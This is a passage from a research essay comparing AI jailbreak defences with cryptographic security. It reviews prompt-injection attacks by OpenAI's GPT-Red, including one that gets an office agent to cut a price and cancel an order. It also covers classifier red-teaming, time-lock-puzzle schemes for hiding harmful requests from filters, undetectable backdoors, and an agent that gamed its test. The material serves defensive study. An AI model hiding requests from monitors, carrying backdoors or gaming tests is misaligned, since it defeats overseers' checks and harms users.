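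The training also worked less well against attacks it had not included. All the training attacks put their text at the end of the prompt. Large models kept most of their protection when the text came slightly earlier, but no model was reliably protected when the text came at the start.

On models without adversarial training, the odds of a successful attack rose roughly as a power of the attacker's computation. If the exponent were 1, ten times the computation would raise a 1% success rate to about 9%. The gains from more computation did not stop abruptly at any level.

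These were small models doing simple tasks, so the findings may not carry over to a large chatbot. The findings may be more relevant to safeguard classifiers, which do a similar job.

### GPT-Red and self-play

OpenAI has trained on attacks at a much larger scale. It built a language model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models, mostly with prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe training it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn at the same time. The attacker may change one item that the defender will read, such as a web page or an email, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its original task. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's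 recent production models.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a 2025 competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of this lead probably comes from testing draft attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could try its attacks first.

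OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, defines this kind of rate as successful attacks divided by total queries to the defender. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, or a little over 10 bits of work.

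The attempts are probably not independent, because GPT-Red revises its attacks based on the defender's responses. In an experiment with another attacker model, Wallace and colleagues compared a series of revised attacks with the same number of independent attempts. The revised attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of queries. An attacker who learns from failures may therefore need fewer than 1,400 attempts.

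Failure rates may also vary widely between scenarios, as success rates do between requests, and the average would not show this. If the failures were spread evenly over 1% of scenarios, an attacker would need about 14 attempts in one of those scenarios for a 50% chance of a failure.

GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from the same attacker that later tested it. Wallace and colleagues held some task types and some of the strongest attacks out of training, and GPT-5.6 resisted these between just over 50% and 89% of the time. They had chosen many of these attacks for having worked on other models, so the failure rates should be higher than average. GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of attempts at indirect injection, where the attack arrives in material such as web pages. At a 4% success rate, an attacker needs about 17 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

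OpenAI trained several successive models on attacks from increasingly powerful versions of GPT-Red, and the attacks succeeded less often against each new release. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, a gain of about 2.6 bits. But OpenAI hasn't said how much computation it used to defend each model, and the models differed in other ways, so these results don't show how robustness changes with the computation used for defence.

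Self-play also produces better attackers. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including ones they had not trained against. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private for this reason, but a well-funded adversary could train something similar.

The gains may not extend to jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red has had less training. On OpenAI's jailbreak test, which leaves out the external safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5.

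### Longer reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. The amount of reasoning is easier to adjust than the amount of training, because the same trained model can run with more or less reasoning. But the developer pays for the extra computation on every query.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Some of the attacks tried to make a model give a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem or obey an instruction planted in a web page. When the models reasoned for longer, these attacks' success rate often fell to about zero. These results look the most like a steep rise in the attacker's cost, but once no attacks succeed, the experiment can't show how much more work a success would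 take.

Forty human red-teamers also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five reasoning settings, without knowing which setting they faced. They stopped at each setting after finding 20 prompts that worked, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other settings:

| Reasoning setting | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
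| Success of prompts found at other settings | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers' work doubled between the lowest and highest settings but hardly changed across the middle three. With 20 successes per setting, each average is uncertain by about a fifth to a quarter, even if the attempts were independent, so the doubling is only just larger than chance would explain. The paper's table also doesn't give the computation used at each setting, so the attackers' work can't be plotted against it.

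When an automated attacker reworded requests for harmful help, it usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules rather than weak reasoning. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent, so the reworded request might not have broken the model's rules. Giving the model more time to think doesn't help if complying is correct under those rules.

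Attackers can also try to shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and o1-mini was considerably more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of attack.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open-weight models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Across that range, the share of prompt injections that succeeded against QwQ-32B fell from about 65% to about 25%, a factor of 2.6, for up to 160 times as much reasoning. On a log-log plot, the slope between these two points is about 0.19, so doubling the reasoning adds about 14% to the expected number of attempts an attacker needs. The injections came from a fixed collection, and an attacker who adapted to the model might do better.

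Extra reasoning made little difference to harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000.

The extra text can also do harm if outsiders can read it. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning itself contained forbidden content or followed an injected instruction. By that standard, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. They argue that each extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear. But an injected instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no damage, depending on what the attacker wants.

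Reasoning and adversarial training may work better together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already hard to attack. A developer who measured how much extra reasoning helps a model that is easy to attack could therefore underestimate how much it would help a model trained on attacks.

### Safeguard classifiers

Reasoning longer about harmful requests did not help much, but separate classifiers have made a large difference. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one that checks what the user writes and one that checks what the model answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised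 the share of harmless queries refused by 0.38 percentage points, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The 20-fold fall in attack success for 23.7% more computation comes from comparing having classifiers with having none. Taken literally, it is a slope of about 14, but there is no evidence that a second 23.7% increase would reduce the rate another 20-fold. If it did, and each later increase did the same, the defence would come close to having a security parameter.

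Anthropic also invited people to attack the system. In an earlier trial of a prototype that refused too many harmless queries, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over a week attacking the improved version. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions about chemical weapons in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

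The 3,700 hours include everyone's failed attempts, so they are a poor estimate of how long a skilled attacker would need. The prize for a universal jailbreak was $20,000, which by Schechter's method is an upper limit on the cost of breaking the system. Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, and because the company made no repairs during the week.

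Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare an Anthropic system of this older kind with three newer ones. Paid red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and an attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five:

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Real traffic refused |
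|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 28 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. If the older system's overhead was close to the 2025 figure of 23.7%, the new one adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

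This is excellent engineering, but it can't show how the attacker's queries rise with the defence's computation, because computation fell by a factor of 29 while the queries per vulnerability nearly quadrupled. The improvement came from a better design. Only the step from the first system to the second increased both, doubling the attacker's queries for 50% more computation. That gives a slope of about 1.8, but the figure rests on two points and a total of 15 vulnerabilities, and the design changed as well.

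The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is also weaker than the table suggests. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as one in 42,000, which is worse than the oldest system's measured rate. The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and found no universal jailbreak. They also found none for the two-stage system without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts found one with substantial effort and automated tools. After months of development, the UK's AI Security Institute later automated such an attack, which took 660,000 queries and cost $330, using accounts exempt from bans.

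Disguising a request to get it past a classifier can make the answer worse, a loss to the attacker that query counts don't include. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in the form that two such attacks require. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Because the size of the drop varied so much, they expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

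Defenders can set a stricter threshold for a classifier to block queries. This stops more attacks but also more harmless queries, and the strictest possible threshold refuses everything. At a billion queries a day, even a refusal rate of 0.05% affects 500,000 queries, though some of those should be refused. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to similar refusal rates, so their results don't show how much protection a stricter threshold would add.

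A developer could also add more detectors. If they missed attacks independently of each other, each new detector would multiply the attacker's work, as Bellovin wanted, but only add to the defender's. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that detectors can be partly independent. Their probe and their classifier made less similar judgements than two ordinary classifiers did, and together they caught more attacks than either alone. But the researchers tested only pairs, on stored jailbreaks, and an attacker who adapts can look for text that gets past both detectors.

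### Bans and rate limits

A developer can also make each attempt more expensive. If an attack takes N attempts at a price of c each, and an account costs a and survives m suspicious attempts before a ban, the total cost is

N × (c + a/m)

Suppose that a query costs one cent, an account costs $20 and the developer bans each account after 20 suspicious attempts. Each attempt then costs $1.01 instead of one cent. At 198,000 attempts, the rate for the newest classifier system, the attacker's total cost rises from about $2,000 to $200,000.

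This hundredfold increase multiplies whatever the classifiers add to N, so the two defences work well together. But the developer can't keep raising the cost this way. Banning accounts after ten suspicious attempts instead of 20 doubles the cost, and banning them after one raises it to its maximum of $20 per attempt. That rule would also ban many honest people. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 2,000 queries a year can expect one refusal, and a chemist can probably expect more. Identity checks could make accounts harder to replace, but stolen accounts might cost attackers much less than $20.

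Rate limits slow the attacker down. At 100 attempts a day, one account would need over five years to make 198,000 attempts, but 100 accounts could make them in 20 days.

Both measures depend on noticing the attempts. OpenAI says its systems for GPT-5.6 look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. It also says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It says this causes honest users some inconvenience, though they can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. The UK AI Security Institute lists banning malicious users among the available safeguards but gives no figures for how much it adds to an attacker's cost.

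Attackers can avoid bans by practising on a simulation of the target. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack a vending machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red refined its messages on a simulation, then sent them to the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. A limit on suspicious messages to the real agent would not have applied to the practice on the simulation.

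An attacker who runs an open-weight model has no account to ban. Davies, of the UK institute, estimates that such models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

### Hours of expert work

The UK institute has measured the combined effect of these defences by how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. As Davies described, the time rose from ten minutes to over seven hours, a 40-fold difference, between two leading systems released six months apart. At $500 an hour, the cost of the expert's time would have risen from about $83 to $3,500.

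But the two times measure different kinds of work. Finding and applying a publicly known weakness took ten minutes, while inventing a new attack took seven hours. If somebody published the new attack, using it might take ten minutes too. The comparison also has only two data points, and the report doesn't give either developer's spending. The Institute does think spending matters, since it attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them.

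Newer results don't show another 40-fold rise. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request tested, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. The Institute's jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 took hours to days to develop. Most of these newer tests concerned cyberattacks, which may be harder to block than biological misuse because much ordinary programming resembles them. The development times therefore aren't directly comparable.

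Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1.4 million. The security company Penligent, citing the system card, reports that the Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

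## Whether a model can have a true security parameter

None of the measured defence curves rises like a cipher's, but that doesn't prove that no defence's could. Cryptographers build a system around a problem they believe to be hard, and the security parameter is part of that design rather than something they find by measuring attacks.

### What learned refusal lacks

Such a design needs an exact definition of a break, and a secret the attacker must find or a hard problem the attacker must solve. It also needs a proof that any break would reveal the secret or solve the problem, and a setting that makes finding the secret or solving the problem harder.

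For an authentication code, the attacker wins by producing a new message with a valid code, which a program can check. Lin and colleagues offer the closest equivalent for jailbreaks. They define a break, for a given prompt, as an answer that a chosen judge classifies as harmful and that the model gives with at least a threshold probability. Any particular long text is improbable, so they set the threshold as a fraction of the typical probability of a text of that length. The definition is precise, but its results are only as reliable as the judge, which is usually another fallible model. Finding such an answer shows that a break exists, but a failed search is only provisional evidence that there is none.

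Learned refusal doesn't depend on a secret. Developers can keep the weights private, but many successful attacks needed only the text of the model's answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has everything its developer used to make it refuse.

A model's security could rest on a hard problem instead of a secret. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that a basic version of the problem of finding inputs that make a neural network misbehave is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked on every network would also solve thousands of other problems that most experts think have no fast solution. But this worst-case result concerns only the hardest networks. Cryptographers need problems that are hard nearly every time they generate one, and gradient search finds inputs that cause misbehavior in many real models within minutes.

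No known proof connects jailbreaking a chatbot to a hard computational problem. Some theorems, such as the one by Wolf and colleagues about prompts that bring out harmful behaviour, instead suggest that jailbreaks are difficult to rule out. Developers can adjust settings to make attacks harder, but the measured effort an attacker needs has risen only slowly in response.

### Honest and malicious users with the same question

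Only a cipher's owner has the key, so an attacker can't pass as the owner without it, but a chatbot may receive exactly the same words from a legitimate user and an attacker. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak behind Claude Fable 5's withdrawal was little more than a request to fix a codebase. Programmers ask for this every day, and an attacker could use the resulting list of flaws to break in.

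If a filter uses only the text of a prompt, the share of malicious prompts it blocks can exceed the share of honest prompts it blocks by at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of prompt. That distance is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a malicious prompt is in the set and the probability that an honest prompt is. If the distance is 0.3, a filter that blocks 1% of honest prompts can block at most 31% of malicious ones. If attackers send exactly what honest users send, the distance is zero and the filter must block both equally often, however much computing it uses.

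This matters most in cybersecurity and parts of biology, where an answer that helps an honest user can also help an attacker. But few honest people need complete instructions for making a nerve agent, so a filter can more easily tell harmful use from legitimate use in that case.

### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

A filter may not have enough computing power to distinguish malicious prompts from honest ones, even when they differ. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* using time-lock puzzles, which take little work to make but a fixed, much larger amount to solve.

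The original time-lock puzzle uses a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and a random number r. Its solution is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Without the primes, the only known way to find it is to start with r and square it t times, taking the remainder after each squaring. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker, who knows the primes, can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

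For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver must square ten times. The maker calculates that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, so the solution is 2^4 = 16. With a 2,048-bit n and a billion squarings, the maker would need only a few thousand multiplications.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key. After some processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request both look like random bits. A language model normally uses random bits to choose each token, so the attacker substitutes these bits and has a language model write an innocent-looking question. The target model recovers the bits from the question's words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs in much less time than it takes to solve the puzzle can do almost no better than chance at telling this question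 from an ordinary one.

Recovering the bits is tricky because different bits can lead to the same token. If a token has a probability of 3/4, three of the four possible values of two random bits lead to it, and the token doesn't reveal which value the writer used. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the leftover randomness into the choice of the next token. The disguise also takes a lot of text. With a 2,048-bit n, the puzzle alone has roughly 4,000 bits or more, so at 2 bits per token the innocent question would be at least 2,000 tokens long.

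In this construction, the attacker controls the adjustable parameter, t. Raising t takes the attacker very little extra work but forces the filter to do much more. The attacker can keep raising it until the puzzle becomes too long even for the target model. A developer can prevent the attack by giving the filter about as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues therefore conclude that spending on safety must match spending on capability. They consider a weaker filter realistic, since companies use small filters to save time and money. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), adds that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning.

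The theorem establishes that filtering fails for at least one model, and the model in the proof searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle. The earlier version concedes that this behaviour may be contrived. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has to work whatever the model's internals are. This argument is strong when an auditor has to filter an unknown model, but a developer needs a filter only for its own model, which probably doesn't decode puzzles hidden in ordinary prose.

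The theorem also doesn't rule out a probe that reads the model's internal activity, like the one Anthropic uses, because the model has to decrypt the request before answering it. A second filter could also still catch a plainly harmful answer. Ball and colleagues have another theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But that theorem concerns harm hidden behind a puzzle in the output, which appears only when someone spends much longer solving it. They acknowledge that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

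Their experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. Writing jailbreak prompts in simple codes raised the share that got past the Llama Guard 2 filter from 34% to as much as 88%. A small program can undo such codes almost instantly, so the filter's problem was a lack of training on them rather than a lack of computing power. Rapid retraining on a few examples, as Peng and colleagues tried, might fix much of this without making the filter larger.

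### Hidden behaviours with a real key

Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model's maker secretly shares a key with the attacker, no efficient prompt filter works, even one far more powerful than the model. This resembles earlier work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can trigger later.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The check treats part of each loan application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its decision. The company can sell customers small changes to their applications, such as to the last digits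 of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help. If the signature scheme provides 128 bits of security, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for ten years would have at most about one chance in 2^70 of triggering the backdoor. The guarantee requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

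Someone who read the classifier's code might still notice the signature check. For some simple networks that begin with random weights, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor from such a reader too. The company draws the weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, and no efficient test can distinguish them from ordinary random weights unless it can solve a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. But the company uses this backdoor by adding the same secret to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can use it too.

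Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, extended the idea to the type of network behind chatbots. They built cryptographic circuits into the network so that testers can't trigger the hidden behaviour, even with access to all the weights and automated red-teaming. Inspecting the weights might still reveal the circuits. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) aims to remove that weakness with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that is still impractical.

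So a neural network can have a real security parameter. Here it protects the backdoor from testers, and using a longer key takes little extra work and makes the backdoor more secure. A customer who doesn't trust a model's supplier can't rule out a backdoor by red-teaming, however long the tests run.

A developer could try using a signature check as a defence, so that the model shows a dangerous ability only to people with a key. Passing the check without the key would be as hard as forging a signature. But anyone with the weights could remove the check, and a jailbreak might reach the same knowledge without going through it. The loan backdoor doesn't have this problem because it hides only a trigger, with no valuable knowledge behind it to steal. To protect the knowledge itself, the developer would have to encrypt it, and there is no established way to encrypt selected facts that a network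 has learned.

### Where a developer could get one

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and use the label the classifier assigns most often. If that label has probability p under the noise, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the bound by Ford and colleagues. This guarantee is stronger than a cipher's because it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

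But extending the certified distance takes many more noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives a p of at least 0.997 and a certified distance of 2.7σ. With a million copies, the distance is only 4.5σ. The developer could increase σ, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and that an attacker who knows σ can make a larger change.

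For text, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) propose erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. To guard against up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt, a filter checks the full prompt, then checks it with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions must be the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the added text can't hide it. This would stop the 20-token strings that Zou and colleagues used.

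If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens anywhere in a 120-token prompt, though, the filter has to check more than 10^22 versions. The defender's work grows very quickly with the number of tokens allowed, while the attacker only has to add one more. More checks also create more chances of a false alarm. And the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it.

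Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. If the weights don't contain a fact and the model can't work it out, no prompt can extract it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biological material related to weapons out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. The protection withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the forbidden material, far more than defences added after training could.

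That attack took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A processor sustaining 100 trillion operations a second would finish in about 35 hours, which costs about $70 at $2 an hour. The experiment therefore shows that breaking the defence takes more than $70 of computing plus the effort of collecting the text, but not how much more. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A more capable model might also work out missing facts from permitted science, so the protection may weaken as models improve.

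Ordinary access control has a true security parameter. A company can require a digital signature or another cryptographic credential before it lets anyone use a model, and forging a 128-bit credential is infeasible. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

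The guarantee only covers who gets in. Someone can steal a credential or lie to obtain one, and a trusted user can still misuse the model. Access control also fails if the same ability is available elsewhere. For instance, a good enough jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 could give the public the abilities Anthropic had reserved for users of Mythos 5. A developer can prevent this by removing the dangerous knowledge from the public model and keeping it only in the restricted one. The credential's strength would then protect the knowledge from outsiders, as long as they couldn't steal the weights or restore the knowledge to the public model.

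### Assumptions that may fail

Cryptography's own parameters rest on conjectures. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or even that one-way functions exist. A proof that they exist would also prove that P and NP are different, which is still an open question.

In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a widely used conjecture, as Fortnow and Gasarch reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. ETH said that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, takes time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case.

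A subexponential attack need not ruin a security parameter. Suppose the best attack on a cipher fell from 2^k operations to 2^(k/√log₂ k). A 128-bit key would then provide only about 48 bits of security, but a 374-bit key would restore 128 bits. The attacker's work would still grow faster than any polynomial in k. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from Smart, a cryptographer, derives an attack with a similar running time on some lattice problems. The derivation relies on a theorem from the new preprints, and the attack becomes worthwhile only for astronomically large problems.

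The evidence that lattice problems are hard also weakened somewhat in November. Learning with errors (LWE) means solving a large system of linear equations that contain small random errors. Many systems use structured versions, which allow shorter keys. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves these structured versions much faster than expected, as Aaronson explains in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). It would need a powerful quantum computer and would still be too slow to use. Aaronson says generic LWE is apparently unaffected, and Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that the algorithm doesn't weaken systems based on unstructured lattices.

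On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the systems, but said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice work. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring.

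None of the filtering or backdoor theorems assumes the ETH, but some of the other assumptions are now in doubt:

| Result | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filtering, original puzzle | No shortcut for repeated squaring without the factors of n | Doubtful if the RSA weakness concerns factoring |
| Prompt filtering, newer puzzles | A version of LWE | No announced break of generic LWE |
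| Filtering with a shared secret key | One-way functions | No announced break |
| Loan-classifier backdoor | One-way functions | No announced break |
| Backdoor in random weights | Worst-case lattice problems | No announced break for unstructured lattices |
| Backdoor by Draguns and colleagues | A secure hash function | No announced break |
| Obfuscated backdoor | Indistinguishability obfuscation | Leading constructions use elliptic curves, which may be affected |
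| Rabin's encryption scheme | Factoring | Doubtful if the RSA weakness concerns factoring |

Hash functions look safe for now, because one of NIST's post-quantum standards is built from them and the companies say those standards are unaffected. A fast factoring method would help a filter solve the original puzzle, because the filter could use the same shortcut as the puzzle's maker. The attacker would then have to switch to a puzzle based on LWE.

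A system can also fail when the assumption it rests on is sound. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions. In every case, the fault was in what the designers had built on the hard problem, and the problem itself remained unbroken. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

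Cryptographers can respond to such failures by lengthening keys or switching to another hard problem. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. The developer of a jailbroken model has no alternative hard problems to choose from.

### The dispute over the security comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) that AI safety should borrow from computer security, though some researchers doubt that it should borrow so much. An engineer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading a file of passwords and finds a safer place for the file. An engineer with a security mindset tries not to rely on the file staying secret, and stores only hashes of the passwords so that a stolen file is much less useful. Yudkowsky wanted AI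 developers to take the second approach and give a short argument for safety that depends on as few assumptions as possible. Patching jailbreaks one at a time is closer to ordinary paranoia.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that machine learning behaves unlike other kinds of engineering, so lessons from security may not apply. Security is difficult because intelligent adversaries look for flaws, but a developer training an AI system doesn't normally face an opponent trying to make the training fail. The system itself would become such an opponent only if the training had already gone wrong.

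Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection in *AI safety mindset*, an article on the website Arbital. He argued that a powerful search for high scores can expose hidden flaws much as an attacker does. As a small example, the agent in *Claudini* gamed its test even though it had no reason to harm the researchers. This doesn't show that training usually produces an adversary, and Pope could fairly answer that the researchers noticed the problem.

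Pope's main objection is much weaker for jailbreaks, because people are searching for flaws. It is harder to say how much protection is enough. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues defend their contrived model by pointing out that theoretical weaknesses have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in which thieves exploited a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. But this is one case chosen after the fact, and they don't say how many theoretical flaws were never exploited.

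Schechter holds that security should be judged by how hard a system is for real people to break, which suggests a lower standard than 128 bits. A safe that takes a burglar an hour to open is useful if the police arrive in ten minutes. Similarly, a jailbreak that takes an expert several weeks may be an acceptable risk if the developer can detect the attempts and ban the account. That defence is weaker against published jailbreaks and doesn't work for open-weight models.
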